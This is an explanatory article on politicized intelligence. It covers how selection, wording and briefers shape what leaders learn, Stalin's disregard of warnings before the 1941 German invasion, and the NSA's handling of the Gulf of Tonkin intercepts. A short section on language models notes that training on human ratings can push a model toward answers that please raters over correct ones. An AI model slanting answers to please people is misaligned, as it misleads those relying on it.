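# Politicized intelligence and the advisers who shape what leaders know

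## What is politicized intelligence, and how does information reach a leader?

Politicized intelligence is secret information, or a judgment built on it, that someone has shaped to fit a policy. The problem arises because a president or party leader sees almost nothing first-hand of the foreign armies and governments he has to deal with. Spies, eavesdroppers, photo interpreters, analysts and aides each see a part, and he gets their account of it. He may go to war on that account, or fail to prepare for one. Much of the argument about politicized intelligence concerns a few episodes: Stalin before the German invasion of 1941, the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, the count of enemy troops in Vietnam, the Soviet war scare of 1983 and the Iraq weapons estimates of 2002. Researchers disagree about who distorted the intelligence, and in some cases about whether anyone did.

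### From the source to the leader's desk

Suppose a clerk in a foreign defence ministry tells a friend that tanks are going to a depot near the border. The friend tells a case officer, the intelligence official who handles him, and the case officer writes it up. His write-up is raw reporting, which is material from a spy, an intercept or an image that nobody has yet weighed against other evidence. The story is already third-hand. The clerk may have misread what he saw, the friend may want money, and either of them may be working for the other side. So the agency attaches a description of the source, covering how he knows and how reliable he has been, and a caveat about how far the report can be relied on.

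Those labels are easy to leave out, as a recent case in *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) shows. On 16 July 2026 President Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House released a mass of declassified reporting in support. It included a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat him. The note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of the sources, while a more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all four. Curlee is a former CIA analyst and a fierce critic of the administration, so readers may want to discount her account of its motives, but they can more easily check whether the note is dated.

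Next, someone translates the clerk's words. The verb may mean that the tanks will go or only that they are supposed to go, and the translator has to choose one meaning in English. Technical subjects are harder, because everyone in the chain has to understand how, say, a warhead works to preserve the meaning of the sentence.

Far more material arrives than any leader can read, so someone has to select it. Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, told trainees in the early 1970s that collectors are proud of their "nuggets" and pass these raw reports around before any analyst can evaluate them. Davis took this from Kent's lecture notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. Kent added that the habit turns policymakers into junior intelligence officers, some of them quite good. But it also lets an official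 with a case to make pick the reports that support it. Gates (1987), in *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, written when he was the agency's deputy director, said he had seen selective use of raw reporting "routinely in five administrations". Selection can also go wrong unintentionally, when an office readily accepts reports that fit what it already believes and demands stronger proof for those that don't.

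The choice of questions matters as much. If a leader keeps asking whether his neighbour is about to attack, the agency will keep sending him whatever it finds on the subject. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 handbook chapter, Pillar, a CIA veteran of 28 years, points out that the leader then sees a thick file, concludes that there must be something in it, and forgets that it is thick because he kept asking.

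The clerk's story now reaches the analysts. They compare it with photographs, intercepts and whatever they know of that army's habits, then write a finished assessment that gives their judgment and how confident they are in it. In the United States the most formal kind is the national estimate, on which all the intelligence agencies agree, with dissents (recorded disagreements by an agency or an analyst) attached. Readers forget the uncertainty over time. Kent's example was a judgment that something is "probable", by which he meant odds of about three to one. On the day of publication everyone remembers that this leaves one chance in four of being wrong, but some months later readers treat the judgment as certain.

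Review inside the agency can also bias the result. Pillar writes that managers who expect trouble over an unwelcome draft ask harder questions about it and send it back more often, and that analysts respond by softening such drafts or not starting them.

Wording can also change the message a leader receives. From the same facts, an analyst can write that the neighbour is preparing to attack, except for some units that have stayed in barracks, or that it is not preparing to attack, except for some units that have moved up. Moving a sentence from the first paragraph to the ninth also changes the message, which is why analysts fight over first paragraphs. Pillar thinks presentation offers some of the best opportunities for politicization, because the leader is satisfied and the analysts can tell themselves that they never gave up their judgment. He gives the example of a Reagan-era estimate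 on whether Moscow was behind international terrorism. After long negotiation, the agencies avoided writing that the Soviets supported terrorist groups as such, but wrote enough about Soviet help to revolutionary movements that used terrorist methods for the administration to claim the agencies' backing.

The briefer comes last. This is the person, or nowadays possibly the system, that chooses and presents to a leader what others have collected and assessed. In the 1980s a written briefing went to the White House early each morning, and CIA officers carried copies to a handful of other senior officials. A briefer has only minutes, so source descriptions and dissents are the obvious things to drop, and sometimes a superior drops more. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, an hour before a call with the president, a general sat down at her laptop and deleted the graph that showed attacks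 rising. He told her to print what was left, and she did.

### What counts as politicization

The political scientist Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicization as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. In its direct form leaders step in to change a particular conclusion, with rewards for pliable analysts and threats for the rest. In its indirect form they let it be known, without an order, which answer they would like. (He argues that leaders do this when they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need public support for it.)

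John McCone, the CIA's director, interfered directly with an estimate on Vietnam a few months after the agency had wrongly judged that the Soviets would probably not put missiles in Cuba. He sent back a pessimistic draft and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it, and McCone apologised to them after the situation in Vietnam got worse. Pillar, who recounts the episode, considers such direct pressure a small part of politicization. Analysts mostly learn from leaders' public statements what those leaders want to hear, and when the evidence is thin, even a slight awareness of this is enough to sway their conclusions.

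In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his later book, Rovner says that analysts politicize intelligence when they colour their findings to match their own policy preferences. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, offers the best-documented American example. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists argued that North Vietnam was not moving arms through Sihanoukville, a port in neutral Cambodia, because Cambodia's ruler would not allow it. They held this view despite growing contrary evidence, until the officers who had overthrown him produced proof of the shipments. A CIA historian later interviewed the surviving participants. Some had been convinced that the US military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia, and were determined not to give it an excuse. The historian concluded that ordinary intellectual bias had distorted the estimates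 and that policy preferences had reinforced that bias.

Gates describes a similar case in which analysts set out to disprove Secretary of State Alexander Haig's assertion that the Soviets were behind international terrorism. Their early drafts left out the Soviets' extensive and well-documented indirect support for it. The estimate thus faced pressure from senior officials and resistance from analysts, neither of which had much to do with the evidence.

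It is unclear how often analysts slant intelligence for their own ends. Pillar thinks this is rarer than pressure from leaders, because analysts pride themselves on objectivity and would damage themselves by abandoning it. Warner replies that leaders who bend intelligence also damage themselves, and do it anyway. Zulauf reports in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that surveys and evaluations by the US intelligence ombudsperson's office show politicization of all kinds to be rare. That is some evidence against the gloomier accounts, but a survey of analysts can only pick up what analysts notice, and according to Pillar, people make many of the adjustments without realising it.

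Politicized estimates tend to sound more certain than the evidence allows. Hedged findings don't help a leader who wants to win a public argument, so ambiguous material is left out. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) adds that politicization inhibits later reassessment.

Intelligence often fails for reasons other than politicization. Analysts make honest mistakes, and Gates complains that critics often see bias in estimates that were just not very well done. An enemy can plant false reports, which loyal officers then pass on in good faith. A leader may also ignore a correct assessment, which Rovner calls "neglect". Kent held that a warning is complete only when the person warned hears it, believes it and acts on it. Rovner also describes "excessive harmony", in which analysts and leaders share a belief and neither side tests it.

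Politicization is hard to distinguish from honest error in practice. Kent thought the 1962 Cuba estimate was an honest error, because the Soviets had never stationed such missiles abroad and the president's most eminent Soviet experts reasoned the same way. Pillar lists the estimate among his cases of politicization, because the officials who approved it knew that the Kennedy administration had publicly played down the danger. Both may be right, and we cannot know what the analysts would have concluded under a president with no stake in the answer.

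Writers also disagree about how to classify cherry-picking, the practice of using only the reports that support a conclusion already chosen. Curlee treats it as a type of politicization. Rovner classes it as neglect, because the leader takes what he likes from the analysts' work without changing it. Rovner's usage distinguishes a corrupted assessment from a sound one that the leader sees only in part, and these problems call for different remedies. The broader term "slanting" covers both. It means any selection, wording or emphasis that moves the reader's picture away from what the full evidence supports, whatever the motive.

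### How close analysts should sit to leaders

Intelligence analysts' findings may embarrass the policymakers they work for, and the profession has argued since the 1940s about how closely the two groups should work together. Put simply, Kent wanted analysts kept apart from policymakers, while Gates warned that detached analysis goes unread.

Kent had seen the State Department absorb the wartime research branch and split its scholars among the regional policy bureaus, under the officials they were meant to inform. He resigned in 1946, and his 1949 book called for a separate organisation. He thought good management could fix most of the problems of working directly for policymakers, but could not stop analysis from drifting toward what the boss wanted. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* shows that Kent nevertheless conceded in the same book that too much distance was the greater danger,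 since an analyst who does not know what the policymaker is thinking cannot serve him. Kent's view hardened with age, and he later warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

Gates ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, after working on the White House staff, where he had seen what officials scorned. He wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". In support, he quoted Kent's early writing, which compared overprotecting an analyst to piling armour on a knight until he was perfectly safe and useless. But Davis, who was teaching at the agency then, remembers his students citing Kent against Gates.

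Kent and Gates agreed more than their reputations suggest, and differed mainly over which failure to fear more. Everyday experience supports Gates, who reports that policymakers usually ignore unwelcome intelligence. Distance may also protect analysts less than Kent hoped. If they learn what the president wants from his speeches, moving their offices away from policymakers will not prevent it.

### How true reports can mislead

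A briefer can mislead a leader without a single false statement. The following example is constructed, with numbers chosen to make the sums easy.

Suppose a leader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that his neighbour will attack. His agencies collect twelve independent reports, of which four point to an attack and eight point against one. Each report is accurate about the facts it describes (the tanks did move, the officers did go on leave), and each is twice as likely to come in if the conclusion it supports is true as if it is false.

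Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising odds in light of evidence, each report for an attack doubles the odds of one and each report against halves them. A leader who starts at odds of 1 to 1 and sees all twelve reports, four for and eight against, ends at 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. If the briefer passes on only the four reports for an attack, the leader ends at 16 to 1, or about 94%.

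Suppose the leader knows that his agencies collected twelve reports. He can ask for the eight he hasn't seen, or reason about them if he never gets them. If he is sure that this briefer passes on every report of an attack and nothing else, then the missing eight must indicate that no attack is coming, and he puts the chance of an attack at 6%. More likely he is unsure. If he thinks it equally probable that the briefer works that way or, short of time, drew four of the twelve at random, his estimate is about 46%. That is still much too high, but it gives him a reason to ask questions before mobilising.

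The leader's folder looks the same whether it holds four reports out of four, eight or twelve, so without the total he can only guess at the odds. Four out of four would mean a probability of 94%, four out of eight would leave the odds where they started, and four out of twelve would mean a probability of 6%.

Real reports vary in quality and often aren't independent. If a spy says a factory has started up and a photograph shows lorries at its gate, the spy's claim may itself be based on somebody having seen the lorries. A reader who counts the two as separate evidence will be too confident that the factory is running.

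### What a language model is

A language model can translate, select, summarise and draft. It is an AI system trained on text, and it answers a request by producing text a small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In a later stage, people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. They also use ratings from other AI systems, and tasks such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. But when human raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely pleases them, training on their ratings pushes the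 model toward the pleasing one.

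## Did Stalin's advisers keep the German attack plans from him?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and took Stalin by surprise, although his spies, diplomats and border guards had been warning him for months. By one count, he received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. That figure is cited in *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a CIA historian's review of David Murphy's 2005 book of the same title. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, studied Soviet intelligence papers published by Russian editors. He concluded that advisers slanted some of what Stalin read, but that Stalin saw ample accurate warning and refused to believe it. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whose *Grand Delusion* came out in 1999, thinks Stalin made a reasoned misjudgment about Hitler on evidence that looked much less clear then than it does now.

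### What reached Moscow

Stalin received foreign intelligence through more than one channel. Meltyukhov, in *Stalin's Missed Chance*, counts at least five Soviet organisations that gathered intelligence abroad. The two that matter most here could both send reports to Stalin. Military intelligence served the army, while state security, the political police, ran its own foreign spies. State security belonged to Lavrenty Beria's interior commissariat until February 1941, when it became a separate commissariat under Vsevolod Merkulov.

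The first serious warnings came from Berlin. On 29 September 1940, a source code-named Ariets ("the Aryan") reported that Hitler meant to "resolve problems in the east in the spring of next year", according to *Stalin's Blindness*, journalist Andrew Nagorski's Washington Examiner review of Murphy's book. On 18 December, Hitler signed the invasion plan, Barbarossa. Eleven days later, the Soviet military attaché's office in Berlin told Moscow that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March 1941. Moscow asked for clearer information, and on 4 January the office replied that its report was based on a secret order known to very few people.

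This was a remarkable success, but Meltyukhov points out that much was missing or wrong. The source had not seen the order, and nobody in Moscow learned its contents or code name. The source also said that the Germans expected to defeat Britain first, but Hitler's directive called for defeating the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over. It set 15 May as the deadline for preparations.

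More warnings followed in the spring. On 1 March the American under secretary of state, Sumner Welles, told the Soviet ambassador in Washington that Germany was planning an attack. On 26 March the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected one within two or three months. Churchill also sent a warning in April. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, General Vasily Tupikov, the attaché in Berlin, wrote on 25 April that the war would certainly come that year.

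Soviet troops on the border could watch the build-up themselves. German reconnaissance planes flew deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times, according to the introduction to *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), a reprint of the 14 June statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency, denying that war was coming. Beria's own commissariat also reported on the German troops, and the document list in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* includes reports on them that he sent to Stalin on 5 June.

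The legal historian Tomsinov (2025), in *A. Y. Vyshinsky and the Soviet Doctrine of International Law*, uses archival records to trace the last week before the invasion. On the evening of 16 June, military intelligence received a telegram from Berlin reporting persistent talk, in circles close to the German high command, of an attack between 22 and 25 June. In London, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had warned the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Maisky, on 13 June. Maisky was doubtful and asked for figures. On 16 June the Foreign Office told him that Germany had 80 divisions in Poland, 30 in Romania and five in Finland and northern Norway. On 18 June Merkulov told Stalin that German embassy staff in Moscow were sending their wives, children and luggage home. According to the Presidential Library, a telegram from Sofia on 20 June gave the date of the attack as 21 or 22 June.

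Maisky's telegrams show how a messenger could weaken a warning. He usually added sceptical comments to what the British told him, but not when he reported the figures of 16 June. On 21 June Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador to Moscow, who was then in London, told Maisky that he had expected the attack the next day but now thought Hitler had postponed it to the 29th. In his full account Maisky mentioned only the 29th, and added that he had explained to Cripps why he thought an attack very unlikely. This made no difference, because the telegram went to Moscow at eleven in the morning on 22 June, hours after the invasion had begun.

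### Golikov's summary of 20 March 1941

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer, ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940 and, in Steury's words, "insisted on telling the truth to Stalin". Stalin dismissed him in July 1940 and gave the job to General Filipp Golikov. The dismissal came before the September 1940 and March 1941 reports of a German attack, though Nagorski includes them among the reports Stalin was reacting to when he dismissed Proskurov. Proskurov had also been giving Stalin unwelcome news on other matters.

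Murphy found that the service's output changed under Golikov. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of the book, summarises his finding that some reports never reached Stalin and others reached him in a form that fitted his conviction that Hitler would deal with Britain first.

The best-known example is the summary that Golikov sent to the Soviet leadership on 20 March 1941. It was a finished assessment, with the raw reports in the body and the judgment at the end. Golikov listed several versions of a German attack plan, including one in which three army groups would advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, starting around 20 May. The three directions were right, although the report attached the German commanders' names to the wrong groups. He also passed on an estimate from Berlin that war would start between 15 May and 15 June.

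Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack after it had beaten Britain or made an acceptable peace with it. He also told his readers to treat reports that war was inevitable that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps German, intelligence. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, complained in his memoirs that these conclusions took away the value of the rest of the document, as Military Review's *The cause of the catastrophe in the summer of 1941* notes.

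Golikov can be partly defended, because many competent people shared his mistaken judgment that Hitler would finish with Britain before attacking the Soviet Union. Meltyukhov argues that Golikov's material was contradictory and that reports of talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support his view. We know which of the attack plans was accurate because we know what the German army did in June, but Golikov had to assess them in March.

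The instruction to disregard contrary reports is harder to excuse than a wrong estimate of the odds, which an analyst can correct when new evidence arrives. Golikov had told his readers in advance that new evidence of an attack would be false, so they would take further warnings as more British disinformation.

It isn't clear from the evidence whether Golikov believed this. An account of the campaign on Weapons and Warfare says he "either accepted Stalin's view or at least pandered to it". He did not suppress everything. When his Prague station reported that the Germans would attack in the second half of June, he passed the message to Stalin, who returned it with a note in red ink: "English provocation! Investigate!" Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* shows that as late as 3 June Golikov was telling his officers to recheck the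 number of German divisions and to find out what they could about war plans against the Soviet Union, which he would have had less reason to do if he had been certain that there would be no attack.

### Fitin's report and Stalin's reply

State security's foreign intelligence chief, Pavel Fitin, did not soften his warnings. His service had a source code-named Starshina in the German Air Ministry. In mid-June 1941 Starshina told his Soviet handler that the attack was imminent, and Fitin's service sent the report straight to Stalin.

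Fitin describes what happened next in a 1970 memoir, published in English in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin 2015). Stalin summoned him and Merkulov to the Kremlin on 17 June and kept them standing. He asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that the source was a German who shared their politics, had access to the information and had given them no reason to doubt him. Stalin paused for a long time, then said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

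Fitin wrote this almost thirty years later, for an anniversary of his service, so he had some interest in making the service look good. But Russian editors later published a comment that Stalin left on the written report. In it he suggested, with an obscenity, that Merkulov send his "source" in the German air force staff to his mother, and called the man a disinformer.

Stalin's disbelief also affected the men who had brought him the warning. Fitin recalls that he left the room wondering whether his agent had been mistaken. He and Merkulov cabled Berlin at once to have the report checked, but Germany invaded before they got an answer.

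### What happened to people who brought bad news

Murphy uses the careers of the three intelligence chiefs to show what it meant to serve Stalin. A firing squad shot Proskurov in October 1941. Fitin kept his post throughout the war but fell into disgrace afterwards, while Golikov, who had told Stalin what he wanted to hear, prospered.

Proskurov's death explains the reporting less well than it seems to, because he died in the autumn of 1941, months after the spring reports were written. The people who wrote them knew only that he had lost his job, and Fitin still had his.

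Stalin's intelligence chiefs had good reason to be afraid. Fitin writes that Moscow recalled almost all the heads of its foreign stations in 1938 and 1939, and that many of them were "repressed", the Soviet term for arrest, which often ended in execution. He joined the foreign department in October 1938 and was running it by the following May, which suggests how many posts had fallen vacant. Before he went to the Kremlin on 17 June 1941, he and Merkulov both knew that either of them could end up in an "unenviable position" if Stalin disliked something.

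The purge also reduced what the services could find out. Reviewing Gorodetsky's book, Haslam (2000) notes in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. Fear may have distorted the reports, but the loss of experienced officers also left fewer good reports and fewer people able to judge them.

### Why German deception worked

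Germany could not hide the movement of more than a hundred divisions, so German officials spread the story that the troops were in the east to stay out of reach of British bombers while they prepared to invade Britain. The officials dismissed talk of an invasion of Russia as "English propaganda", and Golikov's officers reported this to Moscow. On 4 May the German Foreign Office sent its ambassador in Moscow, Count Schulenburg, instructions for combating rumours of war, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. Meltyukhov believes that even Richard Sorge, the famous Soviet spy in Tokyo, unknowingly passed on German disinformation because he got his information from the German embassy there.

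The most effective rumour was that Hitler would present demands before he attacked. According to a Weapons and Warfare account of the last evening of peace, this false "ultimatum" appealed to Stalin because he would get a chance to bargain if the army on the border was there to extract grain, oil or territory.

The rumour made most of the Soviet evidence useless. A convincing bluff needs troops on the border as much as an attack does, so under Bayes' rule a report that another ten divisions had arrived should barely have changed the odds of an attack. Stalin could therefore read accurate reports of troop movements every day without changing his mind. Only evidence about Hitler's intentions could have shown whether he was bluffing, and it came from spies and foreign governments, whom Stalin suspected of lying.

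He had some reasons for this. Hitler would take an enormous risk by opening a second front while Britain was still fighting. Britain badly needed the Soviet Union in the war, so Stalin would have expected a British warning whether or not it was true. He also thought he knew how Hitler treated his generals. When German troops crossed the agreed line in Poland in 1939, Stalin insisted that they withdraw, and Hitler ordered them back over his commanders' objections. Cynthia Roberts, in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), thinks Stalin concluded from this that Hitler was reliable and that the danger came from an overambitious German army.

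If Stalin's main fear was that some German general would provoke a war that Hitler did not want, it made sense to give no one a pretext. That would explain much of what he did in 1941. Border troops received orders on 5 April to make sure that no bullets fell on German territory in any clash. Soviet gunners let German reconnaissance planes pass.

### A refusal to listen, or a reasonable mistake?

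Gorodetsky's best evidence that Stalin was not simply being obtuse comes from Britain. In the same roundtable, he points out that British intelligence also read the German build-up as pressure on Moscow ahead of negotiations, and that neither it nor Churchill fully grasped that war was likely until the end of May. The flight of Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, to Scotland that month made things worse, because British intelligence used it to keep the Soviets guessing about whether London and Berlin were negotiating. According to Reviews in History, Gorodetsky's book also shows that Stalin's best-placed informants, including Maisky, Golikov and Beria, often sent him equivocal reports.

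Others have made a related complaint about Murphy's evidence. Steury thinks he was too ready to count everything as a warning, such as German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an attack. Meltyukhov objects that Russian editors mostly published the reports that turned out to be right. The figure of 87 warnings therefore tells us less than it seems to, since nobody has given a matching count of reports that pointed the other way. (Meltyukhov has a thesis of his own to protect. He believes that Stalin was preparing to attack Germany, and that is easier to argue if Stalin did not know that Germany was about to attack him.)

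Haslam doubts Gorodetsky's description of Stalin's policy as "rational and level-headed". He asks how that fits a man who destroyed much of his officer corps and foreign intelligence service while Hitler was preparing for war. In Haslam's account, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, made decisions within a tiny circle that distrusted all capitalist states alike, and their subordinates were too frightened to question them.

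Murphy and Gorodetsky disagree less than these exchanges suggest. Gorodetsky accepts that Soviet intelligence gave Stalin precise and reliable information, and that Stalin's policy of appeasing Hitler kept his analysts from judging that information independently. Murphy accepts that German deception was skilful and that some Soviet stations passed on false reports. They disagree mainly about how forgivable Stalin's mistake was.

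The answer probably depends on the month. In March a sensible person could have agreed with Golikov. By mid-June the British had changed their minds and given Maisky their figures, the German embassy was packing, and several sources had named dates within a few days of each other. Stalin had more of the same kind of evidence that persuaded the British, but he did not change his mind.

### Documents to treat with care

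Many accounts of the invasion include a note that Beria supposedly sent to Stalin on 21 June 1941. In it, Beria demands the recall of the Soviet ambassador in Berlin, who he says keeps "bombarding" him with false reports of an attack. He also calls Tupikov a stupid general and assures Stalin that he and his people remember Stalin's wise prediction that Hitler will not attack in 1941.

One reason to doubt the note attributed to Beria is that it illustrates flattery so perfectly. Writers usually quote it without an archive reference. The ambassador answered to Molotov's commissariat and Tupikov to Golikov, so it would have been odd for either to bombard Beria, who had lost control of state security's foreign spies in February. The note is also hard to reconcile with the reports on German troops that Beria had sent Stalin on 5 June. None of this proves that the note is a forgery, but it is too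 doubtful to support an argument.

Murphy relied on two letters from Hitler to Stalin, which supposedly belong to a longer correspondence that has not survived. In one, dated 14 May 1941, Hitler gives his word of honour as head of state that he will not attack. Murphy thought the letters explained why Stalin held out for so long. Steury finds them hard to dismiss out of hand but concedes that others may question them, and HistoryNet's reviewer thinks Murphy's brief discussion of them raises more questions than it answers. The case for German deception is strong enough without the letters.

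A smaller problem with Fitin's memoir is his recollection that the report from the Air Ministry gave 22 June as the date of the attack. The published text contains no date and warns only that the blow could come at any time. Fitin may have confused it with the telegram that military intelligence received from Berlin on 16 June, which did give dates.

### What the advisers changed

No Soviet agent had obtained the Barbarossa directive, so nobody could have kept it from Stalin. His advisers had a great deal of accurate information about the coming attack, and enough of it reached him to warn him. Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence departments served him well and that the responsibility for ignoring them "was his and his alone".

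The contrast between the two services mostly supports him. Golikov told Stalin to discount the warnings and Fitin told him to believe them, and Stalin gave both the same answer. But the comparison is imperfect because Fitin's plainest warning came five days before the invasion, when Stalin had been committed to his view for months and the army had little time left to prepare. It was also a single report from one source. The Soviet services had few analysts who could have combined such reports into an argument, and Golikov, who was best placed to do so in March, had instead argued for discounting them.

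Golikov's slanted reporting may have done more harm to the generals than to Stalin. Fitin's service sent its most important reports to Stalin, Molotov and Marshal Voroshilov. Its material for the army went to military intelligence, so Zhukov, who had to prepare the defence, depended much more than Stalin did on how Golikov chose to present it. A blunter summary in March would have given Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, evidence they could use to argue their case.

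The warnings eventually had some effect. On the evening of 21 June Molotov summoned Schulenburg and asked him why his staff were leaving with their wives. Merkulov had reported their departure three days earlier. Fitin believed that the accumulated intelligence also persuaded Stalin to order the border forces to combat readiness that day, only hours before the attack.

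## What was President Johnson told about the Gulf of Tonkin?

On 4 August 1964, officials told President Lyndon Johnson that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, for the second time in three days. Most historians now think this second attack never happened. Johnson accepted the reports and sent bombers against North Vietnam that night. Within a week, Congress passed a resolution letting him use military force in Southeast Asia as he saw fit.

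The evidence that convinced officials in Washington that a second attack had occurred came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a 2001 study for a classified journal, NSA historian Robert Hanyok concluded that there was no second attack and that people at the agency had withheld the intercepts that would have shown this. A senior NSA official later accepted his first conclusion but disputed the second.

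### A real attack on 2 August

In the summer of 1964 the destroyer USS Maddox was eavesdropping along the North Vietnamese coast from a van lashed to the ship. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast in fast boats, under a covert programme run by the US Defense Department. The two operations had separate commanders, and Captain John Herrick, who led the patrol from the Maddox, apparently didn't know about particular raids. The North Vietnamese had no reason to think the operations were separate. Commandos fired on the island of Hon Me on the night of 30 July, and by 2 August the Maddox was sailing nearby.

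American listening posts followed the attack as it developed. (Gulf times here are seven hours ahead of Greenwich and eleven ahead of Washington. The US Navy's clock was an hour ahead of this, so published accounts differ.) At 10:02 the NSA warned commands across the Pacific that North Vietnam might react to the patrol more severely than usual because of the raids, but it did not send the warning to the Maddox. At 11:44 marines at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted a patrol boat's message about its orders and torpedoes, and they alerted the ship.

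Three torpedo boats approached at about 14:00. North Vietnamese naval headquarters had drafted an order two hours earlier forbidding them to fight by day, but did not transmit it until 14:03, and the boats attacked anyway. The Maddox fired three warning shots at about 15:05, though the administration later insisted that the boats had fired first. The destroyer's guns and jets from a carrier damaged all three boats, and the Maddox was hit by a single bullet.

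Johnson did not retaliate. The intercepted orders contradicted each other, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest note and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and announced that the navy would destroy any force that attacked again.

### The night of 4 August

At 18:15 on 4 August the marines at Phu Bai sent a Critic, the most urgent class of intelligence message, warning of a possible operation against the patrol that night. At 18:40 they named three boats with orders to prepare for "military operations". They had intercepted only the first part of the order, which mentioned no target. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could just be a voyage. A navy listening post at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same order as an instruction about refuelling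 a damaged torpedo boat. But San Miguel sent its version at a lower priority, and it came out two hours after the shooting had stopped.

Herrick didn't know the marines had supplied the target themselves. He told his superiors he had information that an attack was imminent and headed out to sea in stormy weather with one important radar broken on each ship.

From about 20:00 the destroyers' radars picked up objects that vanished after a few sweeps. At 21:34 one seemed to be closing on the Maddox at nearly 40 knots. It turned away at 6,200 yards, and officers thought it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese doctrine called for firing torpedoes from less than 1,000 yards. The destroyers opened fire at about 21:40. Over the next two hours the Turner Joy fired some 300 rounds, and the crews reported more than two dozen torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the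 Maddox's sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers, reflected off their rudders whenever they turned. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the torpedo boat named in the warning was under tow, along with another that the Americans had damaged on 2 August. The two patrol boats also named in the warning spent the night helping with the salvage.

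### The afternoon in Washington

McNamara told Johnson about the Phu Bai warning at 9:12 a.m. Washington time. The shooting began mid-morning, and Johnson heard of the battle at about 11:00. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history from 1995, records that Johnson authorised an air strike over lunch with McNamara and other senior advisers.

At 13:27 Washington received a message from Herrick, the officer on the scene, which the U.S. Naval Institute quotes in its account of the incident. He wrote that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather and overeager sonarmen, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. An hour and twenty minutes later he wrote again to say he was certain the original ambush was genuine, though what followed was confusing.

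At 15:33 the NSA issued a translation of an intercepted North Vietnamese message that looked like a report on the battle. The writer claimed to have shot down two planes in the battle area and added that "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay".

McNamara called Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander, at 16:08 and asked whether there might have been no attack. Sharp thought there was a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike until they knew more. At 17:23 he called the Pentagon to say that the NSA's translation "pins it down better than anything so far".

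McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed five reasons for believing in the attack, and three of them depended on the same translation. Two of these, the shots at American aircraft and the loss of two boats, came directly from it. The third was Admiral Sharp's judgment that an attack had taken place, and the translation had convinced him. The other two reasons were sightings of lights by sailors.

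The strike aircraft took off at about 23:30, and Johnson announced the raid on television at 23:36. Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August with two dissenting votes.

### How the NSA handled the intercepts

The translation that convinced Sharp was wrong in several ways. San Miguel had intercepted two messages a few minutes apart, and the NSA combined them into one, although the second had its own message number. In the first, the sender claimed to have shot at two planes and damaged at least one, and wrote that "we sacrificed two comrades". In the second, he reported that people had seen enemy aircraft fall into the sea and that an enemy ship was perhaps damaged.

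Hanyok thinks the first message was about 2 August, when the North Vietnamese did fire at American jets and lose men. The second probably described how observers near the coast interpreted the flares and star shells on the night of the 4th. After the agency combined the two messages, the casualties from 2 August looked like losses in a second battle on the 4th.

The NSA's version also changed "comrades" to "ships". The Vietnamese words, *dong chi* and *tau*, are nothing alike. According to a telephone transcript that Hanyok later cited, San Miguel's reference to comrades had been part of the reason for doubt that afternoon. Sharp dropped his doubts when he saw the NSA's wording.

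The time of the message should have kept anyone from reading it as a report on the battle. A North Vietnamese radio operator had logged it for transmission at 22:42, almost an hour before the destroyers stopped firing. Headquarters in Haiphong probably sent it, relaying someone else's report, so the original author must have written that report at or before the start of the supposed battle. The NSA's analysts did not point this out. They knew only that the intercept fell within the period of the fighting. One linguist remembered the decision to send it out as a kind of coin toss.

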